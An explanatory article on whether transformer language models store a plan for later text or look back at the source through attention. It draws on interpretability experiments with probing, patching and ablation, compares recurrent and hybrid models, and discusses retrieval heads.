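# Do language models store a plan for what they will write, or look back at the text when they need it?

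## How a transformer reaches earlier text, and what it would mean to defer a plan

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer can write a faithful summary of a long document, or a couplet whose second line rhymes with the first. In both cases, the later words have to fit something that came earlier.

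A model could manage this in two broad ways. It could work out some of the later words in advance and keep them in its internal state as a stored plan. Or, because a transformer can read any earlier part of the text at every step, it could leave the content there and fetch or work out each word only when it is due. The second approach is called deferral, and the earlier text that contains or determines the later words is called the source text. A recurrent network, whose memory has a fixed size, cannot reread its input this way.

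Researchers can look inside a model to see whether it stores a plan or looks back at the text when it needs to. Most of their evidence comes from small and mid-sized models that anyone can download and inspect, and it may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

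Neither block replaces the vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the steps at layer $l$ and position $i$ as two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l$$

The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

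*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Information that one layer writes into the stream stays there for later layers to read, unless some layer removes it. An attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) uses only a small part of the stream's vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so one vector can carry many separate signals. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the arrangement to an addressable memory.

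### Attention and the key-value cache

Attention is how information gets from one position to another. For each position, an attention head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents what would be useful at the current position, the key represents what a position has on offer, and the value is the content that the head will pass on. In the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key:

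$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{T}$ gives a score for each pair of positions, which is high when the query and key vectors point in similar directions. Softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if three earlier positions score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head's output is mostly the first position's value with a little of the other two.

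People can interpret how some heads do this. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of things and then asked it to find, say, the fruit. In certain heads, the query at the end of the prompt encoded something like "is this a fruit?", and the key at each list item encoded what kind of thing it was. When the researchers copied the "fruit" queries into a prompt with a different list and question, the model picked out the fruit from the new list in about 86% of cases.

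The keys and values of all earlier positions don't change when a model writes a new token, so software saves them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and attention reads it at every step.

The cache saves time, but all the information in it comes from the residual streams. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, deleted the cache in six models of up to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything from scratch. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, they wrote exactly the same text as with the cache.

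### Looking back means reading something stored

The keys and values at a given layer come from residual vectors that have already passed through all the layers below, so attention reads the network's processed version of the text rather than the raw text. By the middle layers, the vector at the word "bank" may encode that this bank is beside a river, and that the person on it is the sister from the previous sentence. Elhage and colleagues suspect that positions often reserve part of their vector for information about other tokens. When a head looks back at a word, it therefore retrieves information that the model has already computed and stored.

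A model that forms a complete plan at a line break still has to look back at that plan when it processes later tokens. Each later position starts with a fresh vector for its own token, and the only things that reach it from earlier positions are the written tokens and whatever attention brings in. Depth also limits this access, because attention at each layer reads the vectors that the layer below produced. If the plan forms only at layer 40 of the line break, later positions cannot read it in layers 1 to 40.

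A model therefore always does some storing and some looking back. Cases can differ in how much of the later output the model had already worked out, at which position it stored that information, and how much work was left when it had to produce the word.

A prompt might contain a recipe followed by a request to list the ingredients. The information about the ingredients may stay at the recipe's tokens, with attention heads copying each ingredient into the output in turn. Alternatively, the model may assemble the whole list at one position before it writes anything, perhaps at the last token of the request, and read the items from there. A position that gathers information about later output and supplies it in this way is called a planning site.

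A planning site could also hold much less than the full list, such as a gist ("baking ingredients") or a pointer ("start at the second line"), and the model would look up the wording later. If the user asks for the ingredients sorted by supermarket aisle, an order that appears nowhere in the recipe, the model might hold no plan. It could work out at each token which items remain and which should come next.

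Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of a pointer in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their account, the model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream next to the content it labels (the payload). The other, the pointer, sits at the later token where the model will use the payload. The pointer forms a query that matches the address's key, and attention then carries the payload to the later token. Until then, that token holds enough information to find the payload but not the payload itself.

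### What the order of the text rules out

In a transformer that writes text, the attention mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, so softmax gives those positions a weight of zero. The vector at position $j$ starts out depending only on token $j$ and its place in the text, and each layer updates it using only positions up to $j$. So however many layers there are, everything the model computes and caches at position $j$ depends only on tokens 1 to $j$.

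If a model reads a document before a question, its cached representation of the document is the same for any question. A plan for answering that particular question can therefore form only from the question onwards. The cached representation can still contain facts in a form that is easy to retrieve, and it may contain preparation for common questions. Prakash and colleagues give this constraint as a reason why a model would learn to use pointers, since it cannot resolve every possible question while reading a story but can label the facts for later.

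The argument does not apply when an instruction comes before the document, or to the encoder in the original translation model, where every position can read the whole input.

Sharma and colleagues found that the order of the text changes how a model picks items from a list. When the question came after the list, the model filtered the items at the end, by attention. When the question came first, the model mostly checked each item as it read it and stored a flag in that item's representation. To test this, the researchers replaced a wrong item's representation with one from a run where that item had been the right answer. With the question first, the model then chose that item, even though it didn't fit the question in the prompt. With the question last, the swap had little influence. The two methods are not exclusive, and the attention heads that do the filtering stayed partly active even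 when the question came first.

The effect also shows in models' answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial models with each prompt repeated, so that the second copy of a document could attend to the first copy of the question. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. On a task that lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, which suggests that the gain came from rereading, not from the extra length.

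The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the benefit nearly disappeared when they reasoned step by step before answering. Leviathan and colleagues point out that such reasoning often already begins by restating the prompt.

### How much room there is

A rough count gives a sense of why deferral might pay. Llama 3.2 3B is a small open model from Meta with about 3 billion parameters. Its configuration, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2._model_builders*, sets 28 layers, a residual vector of 3,072 numbers, and 24 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Dividing 3,072 by 24 gives a head size of 128, which matches the copy of the configuration on Hugging Face. Each token then adds one key and one value per set, in every layer:

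$$2 \times 28 \times 8 \times 128 = 57{,}344 \text{ numbers}$$

For a source text of 1,000 tokens, the cache holds 57,344,000 numbers. One residual vector at a planning site holds 3,072, so the cache is nearly 19,000 times larger. It would be fairer to compare the source text's cache with the 57,344 numbers that the planning site itself adds to the cache. The ratio is then 1,000, because the source text has 1,000 positions and the planning site is one.

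Neither ratio measures usable information. All 57 million numbers are computed from the 1,000 tokens, and choosing one token from this model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the source text contains at most about 17,000 bits. A vector of 3,072 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 49,000 bits, so in principle a single vector could store the whole source word for word.

A real network is very unlikely to use the space that way. Later layers can only use what their learned matrices can pick out of the vector, and many signals compete for the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expect demand for the residual stream to be very high, since a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The count shows that deferral gives a model access to a great deal of processed material without extra storage, but only experiments can show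 how much of a paragraph fits at one planning site.

### Four ways to test for a plan

Probing tests what information a representation contains. Researchers collect activations (the vectors inside the network) from many runs and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict something from them, such as a word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is decodable at that position. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that on general prose their probes did no better at eight tokens' distance than a guess from word frequencies. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, use decodability as their working definition of planning, but they caution that a powerful probe may infer a plan the model never formed, because the topic alone makes certain words likely. They also caution that a probe may miss a plan that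 has a form it cannot read or is spread over many tokens.

Researchers use activation patching to test what a representation does. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the matching place in the other, and see whether the output changes. Prakash and colleagues used pairs of short stories about characters filling containers with drinks, where the right answer was coffee in the first story and tea in the second. They replaced the vector at the final token of the first prompt with the one from the second. At layers above 56, the answer changed to tea, so by then the vector held the answer itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to beer, which was not the right answer to either prompt. Beer had the same place in the first story as tea had in the second. At those layers the vector held a pointer to that place, and the model used the copied pointer to look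 up the drink in the first story.

Steering pushes a representation in a chosen direction instead of replacing it. A common method is to average the activations over many prompts of one kind, subtract the average for another kind, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the representation while the model writes. Ma and Rui built such vectors from 1,000 prompts and used a strength of 1.5. Because steering adds one general direction, it disturbs the rest of the vector less than a patch does, but it needs more data. With either method, a representation may influence the output only because researchers inserted it at a place the model does not normally use, as Ma and Rui acknowledge about their own patches.

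In attention ablation, researchers stop chosen heads or positions from attending to part of the text and see what the model can no longer do. Sharma and colleagues found 79 heads, under 2% of the model's total, that mattered for picking an item from a list. When they stopped the last token from attending through those heads to anything but the marker at the start of the text, accuracy fell to 22.5% on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Doing the same to 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. The effect depends on the task. When the model had to count the matching items, cutting the heads the researchers had found for counting left accuracy at about 90%.

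Information is decodable if a probe can recover it, and causally used if changing it changes the output. Information can be decodable without being causally used, so probing alone can't show that a model uses it. In rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but patching the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of those models. A line break that attends to the previous word will pick up information about that word's sound whether or not any later token uses it.

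The table lists what each possibility predicts for tests run after the model has read the source text and before it has written any of the words in question.

| Possibility | Probing: where are the later words decodable? | Activation patching: where does a swap change them? | Steering at the planning site | Attention ablation: later tokens cannot read the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content left at the source positions | At the source positions | At the source positions | Little effect | Output fails |
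| Full plan at a planning site | At the planning site, in detail | At the planning site | Output shifts to the new content | Output survives |
| Gist or pointer, then lookup | At the source; the planning site gives only a topic or location | At both: the source supplies the content, the planning site selects it | Topic shifts, or the model fetches a different passage | Topic may survive, details fail |
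| Fresh recomputation at each token | Nowhere until they are due | At the source positions | Little effect | Output fails |

Three of the four tests cannot distinguish content left in place from content recomputed afresh. Probing can, but only by finding nothing, and Pochinkov and colleagues explain why such a null result is weak evidence.

Results can also mislead in the remaining cases. If the output survives when later tokens cannot read the source, the model may have stored a plan at one site, or several tokens in between may each have picked up part of the content and passed it on. Patching one head may have no effect because other heads compensate, a problem that led Sharma and colleagues to patch whole groups of heads at once. And once the model has written the first few words of its answer, later tokens can read those words too and recover the direction of the answer from them.

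## Translating and copying with and without access to the source

The first neural networks that translated whole sentences could not look back at the source text. One recurrent network, the encoder, read the sentence a word at a time and kept updating a single vector. A second network, the decoder, wrote the translation a word at a time, combining that vector with its own current state and the word it had just written. The vector was the same size for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty, and it was the decoder's only information about the source. Translations got worse quickly as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. They let the decoder consult the source again for every word it wrote.

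### From one vector to one per word

In the new design, the encoder keeps a vector for each source word. It reads the sentence once forwards and once backwards, and joins its two states at word $j$ into a vector $h_j$, which summarises the sentence with a focus on the words around $j$. Before the decoder writes word $i$, a small network $a$ compares the decoder's current state, $s_{i-1}$, with each of these vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average replaces the fixed vector $c$:

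$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

This is an early form of attention. The transformer, three years later, kept attention and dropped the recurrent networks.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained both designs on the same 348 million words of English and French text, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with up to 50. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the single-vector model scored 17.82 and the attention model scored 26.75. The attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the single-vector model trained on sentences of up to 50.

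The single-vector models' scores fell sharply as sentences got longer. The attention model trained on longer sentences showed no decline, even at 50 words or more. This pattern is better evidence for a bottleneck than the overall scores, because the attention model's encoder also read each sentence backwards, which may have raised its scores at any length.

One test sentence explains that an admitting privilege lets a doctor admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector model translated the first part correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé" ("based on his state of health"). The words "status" and "health" may have left some trace in the vector, but the relation between them was lost. The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

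The attention weights also show roughly where the decoder looked. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, the weights jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. For "the man", the decoder gave weight to both words when it wrote "l'", because the form of the article depends on the noun. The source supplied the content, but the decoder still had to work out each French word and keep track of its place in the sentence.

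### A state that does not grow

Recurrent language models have returned in recent years because their fixed-size memory reduces the compute needed to process long texts. They are a natural control for testing whether models store or look back, because a recurrent model has no cache to look back at and must carry whatever it will need in its state.

Linear attention is one way to build such a model. It starts from ordinary attention, which people call softmax attention when they compare the two, and removes the softmax. Without it, the order of multiplication no longer matters: $(QK^{T})V$ equals $Q(K^{T}V)$. The model can therefore add up the products of keys and values as it reads and throw the individual keys and values away. As Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write it, the state $S_t$ after token $t$ and the output $o_t$ are

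$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{T}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{T} q_t$$

where $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query. The state is a matrix whose size depends on the length of these vectors and not on the length of the text.

A small example shows why it fills up. Take vectors of two numbers, and store the value $(3, 5)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(2, 7)$ under the key $(0, 1)$. The state is then

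$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a query of $(1, 0)$ returns exactly $(3, 5)$. In two dimensions only two keys can be perpendicular, so a third key has to overlap with the others. If the model adds the value $(10, 0)$ under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same query of $(1, 0)$ returns $(9, 5)$. The third entry has corrupted the first. Larger states have room for more perpendicular keys, and trained models tolerate some overlap, but interference grows with every entry. Softmax attention avoids this because it keeps every key and value separately and can give nearly all its weight to the best match.

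Newer designs manage the limited space more carefully. Some multiply the old state by a factor below 1 at each step, so that older material fades. DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, uses another rule:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{T})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{T}$$

When $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, this replaces the value the state currently returns for that key with the new value.

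In the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained, each layer's state holds 131,072 numbers, in eight heads of 128 by 128. A softmax layer with the same heads would cache 2,048 numbers per token. After 64 tokens its cache would be the same size as the state, and after 4,096 tokens it would be 64 times as large.

### What copying needs

Copying a passage word for word is the simplest test of this difference, and in 2024 it was the subject of both a proof and a set of experiments. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered any model with a fixed-size state, whatever its internal design. Suppose the state can take $|S|$ different values, and the task is to copy a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$. The state at the end of reading determines everything the model then writes, so the model can produce at most $|S|$ different copies.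 There are $D^L$ possible strings, which gives

$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

The state therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the string.

A transformer doesn't face this limit, because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by finding where the last $n$ tokens written appear in the source, then writing the token that follows them there. If $n = 3$, the source is "the red kite flew over the hill" and the model has written "the red kite", it finds those three words and continues with "flew". With $n = 1$ the rule could fail, because "the" occurs twice. For a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$, the chance that a sequence of $n$ tokens repeats is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is less than 1% for 300 letters from an alphabet of 26 with $n = 5$.

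This rule is pure deferral. The model has no stored plan for the copy, and it doesn't need to store its place in the source because it can find that place from the words it has just written.

Jelassi and colleagues found signs that a trained transformer works this way. They trained a small transformer to copy random strings, then gave it strings in which one short sequence appeared twice, usually followed by a different token each time. Accuracy stayed about the same when the repeated sequence had up to four tokens, and fell when it had five or more. A model that matches the last five or so tokens would fail in this way, whereas a model that had stored the string in order would have no particular trouble with a repeat. However, this transformer was trained only on copying, and a general language model may do more than match recent tokens.

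Transformers also needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, when each model had about 160 million parameters. When both kinds of model trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens, the best transformer stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens, while the fixed-state models failed almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training.

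In another task, a model had to find a given sequence in a text and write what came after it. The fixed-state models did poorly on longer texts when the sequence came after the text, but did perfectly when it came first. They then needed very little memory, because they could store the short sequence and ignore everything that didn't match. The order of the input also changed how much transformers had to store when they picked items from a list.

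Pretrained language models showed the same gap. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of recurrent models trained on the same text that predicted it slightly better. Each model saw a passage twice and had to write it a third time. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, copied far better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. When the researchers shuffled the words to make the passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token passage correctly.

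But the largest Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold these passages, as Jelassi and colleagues point out. The proof therefore can't explain the failure. Either these models could not use their states that efficiently, or they had not learned to during training.

### Room in the state that ordinary training leaves unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto separated these two explanations. They first measured how much a state can hold when a model is trained only to remember. The model read a list of random key-value pairs and had to give the value when a key appeared again. The number of pairs it got right grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With the state size fixed, changing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference.

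This ratio also held at the scale of a language model. A single DeltaNet layer with 131,072 numbers in its state retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs, and another such layer reproduced a sequence of 4,096 random tokens with 90.4% accuracy. Choosing a token from the vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a state that holds one token for every 35 numbers uses only a small fraction of its bits. Even so, one layer held thousands of tokens, and the language models have 20 layers.

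The researchers then tested language models with about 340 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens of web text in windows of 4,096 tokens. Each model read a passage twice in a row, and the researchers measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. They always supplied the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing), which makes the test easier because a model can guess many tokens from the wording so far. DeltaNet predicted about half the tokens correctly without an earlier copy, so 50% is the baseline for a model that gains nothing from the source.

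With a source of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model reached 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet had just read the exact text it was predicting, but this raised its score only about six percentage points above its 50% baseline. With a source of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about that baseline.

The softmax model did even worse at that length, at 33%, but for a different reason. Its source and copy together came to 8,192 tokens, twice the window it had trained on. Its cache held everything it needed, but the model could not use that information at those distances. Access to the source helps only if the model has learned to look back that far.

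The researchers then trained both models directly on copying, using sources of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy rose from about 50% to 99.8%, and the softmax model copied perfectly. Further training on longer sources brought DeltaNet's accuracy to 98% at 16,384 tokens.

Copy training changed DeltaNet's weights but not the size of its state, so a lack of room cannot explain why it had failed at 4,096 tokens. Much of the gap arose because ordinary training had not taught the model to keep passages in a form it could reproduce. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which also compares transformers with linear models, notes that a linear model may fail when it stores information or when it reads it back, and that the two failures look the same from outside. DeltaNet's accuracy scores therefore don't show which of the two occurred.

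Learning to copy made DeltaNet much worse at ordinary prediction. Its accuracy on text with no earlier copy dropped from 49.4% to 22.4%. Capacity also matters when the source is long. Before the training on longer sources, the copying version of DeltaNet had declined to 62% at 16,384 tokens, and even afterwards it reached only 77% at 32,768.

Ordinary text gives a model little incentive to learn this. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare two-token sequence that has already appeared in the same text. They raised the incentive during the last fifth of training by repeating some sentences and giving more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Across four linear models, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 points on average, though general prediction became modestly worse. One of the models reached 48.9% when trained this way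 from the start, close to the 52.1% of a softmax model with ordinary training.

The remaining advantage of softmax attention is clearest when a rare token reappears with the same token before it. When this happened after a gap of at least 512 tokens, the linear models' prediction loss exceeded the softmax model's by 0.52 to 0.85 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error). When a different token came before it, the difference was at most 0.20 nats. This fits the matching rule that Jelassi and colleagues described, in which the model searches the earlier text for a match to the last few words.

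### Where hybrid models do their looking up

Many recent open models are hybrids that use mostly recurrent or linear layers, with a few softmax layers in between. According to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every softmax layer, and IBM's Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine recurrent layers for every one. Since a hybrid has both a fixed-size state and a cache, researchers can see which it uses to retrieve information from earlier in the text.

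For retrieval, hybrid models rely mostly on the cache. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked three hybrids about it. When they switched off all the attention heads, accuracy fell to 0% in each model, even if they repeated the text and the question. One of the three, Jamba-Mini-1.6, still retrieved nearly perfectly when they kept only about 15% of its heads.

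They also tested when the lookup happens. When they blocked attention to the hidden sentence only while RecurrentGemma-2B wrote its answer, its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. When they instead switched off attention throughout the reading phase and restored it for the answer, accuracy rose to 68.8%. The attention layers therefore didn't have to gather anything in advance, and retrieved the information while the model was answering. The increase is odd, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but noise is unlikely to explain the difference between 3.7% and 68.8%.

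*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. After a hybrid model had read a text, the researchers kept either its cache or its recurrent state, reset the other, and then had the model read the question. They conclude that the model cannot look up particular items in its recurrent state.

Michalak and Abreu went further and concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but later experiments contradict this. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the answer first became available at one softmax layer, the twentieth of 32. When they cut the network off before that layer, it did no better than guessing. But removing just the first linear layer reduced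 accuracy to 5% or less in all the models they studied, even with every softmax layer intact.

Zeng and colleagues used activation patching to test what the linear layers did. They took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the final token only, they copied the output of the three linear layers just before that softmax layer from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. Copying the same layers' output at the positions of the list did not have this effect.

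So the linear layers carry information about which key to look up, and the softmax layer uses it to find the value in the source. In the earlier account of lookbacks, this makes the recurrent state the pointer and the cache the payload. A pointer to one of eight keys takes little space, so it suits a small state. In larger Qwen3.5 models, several groups of linear layers share this work, each guiding the next softmax layer, so a single patch may not capture it.

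*The Key Handoff* (2026) reports the same division of labour in four hybrids, except that a recurrent layer after the last attention layer can sometimes retrieve a pair from its own memory. Recurrent layers can therefore store and retrieve some content, as training DeltaNet to copy also showed. In a hybrid, training may put little pressure on them to learn this because attention is available.

If access to the source replaces storage, a model with access should need a smaller state. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, using Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They ranked its 512 attention heads by how much each mattered for looking up values in a list, kept the top few, and trained recurrent components to replace the rest.

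| Attention heads kept | Looking up a value in a list | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge tasks, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 101.4% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 101.3% |
| Original model, all 512 | 99.3% | 78.6% | 100% |

Ten attention heads, 2% of the total, restored most of the lost ability. On questions that depend on general knowledge, the model with no attention heads did as well as the original. With the important heads in place, the researchers could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss. They suggest that purely recurrent models often need large states because they can't look back at the text.

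Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention...*, found the same trade-off by shrinking the state. They trained a translation-style network with attention to recall lists of words, and it relied more on what attention retrieved from the earlier steps when its state was smaller.

### Copying without a plan, but not without storage

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a model with access to the source does not need to store it a second time to copy it. Copying is also the easiest case for deferral, because the next word is already in the source and the model can use the words it has just written to find it. Translation requires more, as with the French article before "homme", and for a rhyme or a summary there may be no single place in the source to look.

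Transformers also process the source as they read it and store the results, which attention reads later. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick et al., 2025) describes two kinds of attention heads that do this. Gather heads summarise each segment of the text into one token, and aggregate heads later fetch what the model needs from those summaries. In one example, a list contains the line "scallops:50". A gather head moves both the word and the number into the vector at the line break, before the model is asked about either. When the model has to give the number for scallops, an aggregate head reads it from that vector.

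A model that can look back at the text may also form a plan if a plan makes the next words easier to predict. Comparing architectures can't rule this out, because it tests what a model needs, and a transformer could store a plan it doesn't strictly need.

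## Looking up a fact in a long document or story

A model that has just written "the red kite" can find those words in the source and copy the words that follow. Answering a question is harder because the question rarely repeats the words just before the answer. To report what a travel guide recommends doing in San Francisco, a model has to find a passage by its subject and then write out what it contains. Researchers have traced this kind of lookup to a small share of a model's attention heads, and have followed it almost layer by layer in short stories.

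### Induction heads

Trained transformers contain induction heads, which apply a simple version of the matching rule for copying. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains the name "John Smith". When "John" appears again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely as the next word.

The process takes two layers. In the first, an attention head copies information about "John" into the vector at the next token, "Smith". In the second, the induction head at the later "John" attends to "Smith", because that token's vector records that "John" came before it, and copies that word to the later position. This works only if the text repeats itself.

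### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that can find an answer without such a repetition. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model answers a question about one short sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. Few people would suggest this, so a model that gives this answer has almost certainly taken it from the text.

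For each token the model wrote, the researchers checked where each head's attention was strongest. They counted the token as copied by that head if the strongest attention fell inside the needle, on the same token that the model was writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model writes all six. One head attends most strongly to the matching word in the needle when the model writes "eat", "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", but not when it writes "a" or "in". The head's score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

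Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. A few heads were active for every needle, while weaker ones responded only to certain phrases.

Retrieval heads form during a model's initial training. When developers trained a model further, to handle longer texts or to chat, largely the same heads kept retrieving information from the text. The heads' retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

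The researchers then removed the output of the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads removed, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Without their retrieval heads, the models still wrote fluent sentences, but they made up answers, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When only the strongest heads were missing, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. Each head seems to supply part of the needle, and the model had no other complete copy to use.

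Masking a head doesn't show when the lookup happens, because it would also stop the head from helping to build a plan in advance. The retrieval score is better evidence of timing, because it counts attention to a word only at the step when the model writes that word. A head with a high score is reading the answer from the source as the model writes it. This fits Michalak and Abreu's finding that the hybrid model lost nearly all its accuracy when they blocked its view of the hidden sentence only during the answer.

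Retrieval heads also matter outside this artificial test. Wu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model about recent news articles, whose content it could not have learned in training. Masking retrieval heads reduced its scores by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

The effect on reasoning depended on whether the model wrote out its steps. The researchers tested the same model on exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts. When it gave only a final answer, masking either kind of head changed little, presumably because the answer came mostly from knowledge in the model's weights. When it reasoned step by step (chain of thought), masking retrieval heads significantly reduced its accuracy. The model typically erred by overlooking information in the question and inventing something in its place. A model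 reasoning step by step therefore has to keep going back to the question, and often to its own earlier steps, rather than forming a plan once and writing it out.

### Finding a passage by meaning

The retrieval score only counts exact copying. If a guide recommends "a sandwich in Dolores Park" and the model writes "have a picnic", a head that found the passage gets no credit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed a score that does not depend on the wording of the answer. It measures how much attention the tokens of the question give to the passages that contain the evidence:

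$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t_q \in q} \; \sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ contains the relevant passages, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to document token $t_d$ from question token $t_q$. If a question has two tokens, and a head gives the relevant passages 0.3 of its attention from the first token and 0.5 from the second, the head's score is the average, 0.4.

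Zhang and colleagues calculated this score on 70 questions about long chats with an assistant. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring heads were also among the 32 best copying heads. Masking the 32 highest-scoring heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the copying heads did much less harm, even though the researchers had used the needle test to find them.

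The researchers also used the heads to search the text, ranking each passage by how much attention it received. On questions that required evidence from several places in a long chat, 16 query-focused heads found 85.6% of the relevant passages. The same number of copying heads found 81.5%, all the model's heads together found 73.2%, and random heads found 59.8%. When the researchers gave the model the top-ranked passages instead of the whole text, its answers improved by more than 10% on two benchmarks.

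The new score measures attention from the question, so it shows that some of the search happens before the model writes anything. By the end of the question, the model could already have the gist of the right passage, or even the answer. The score can't show whether the model looks again later.

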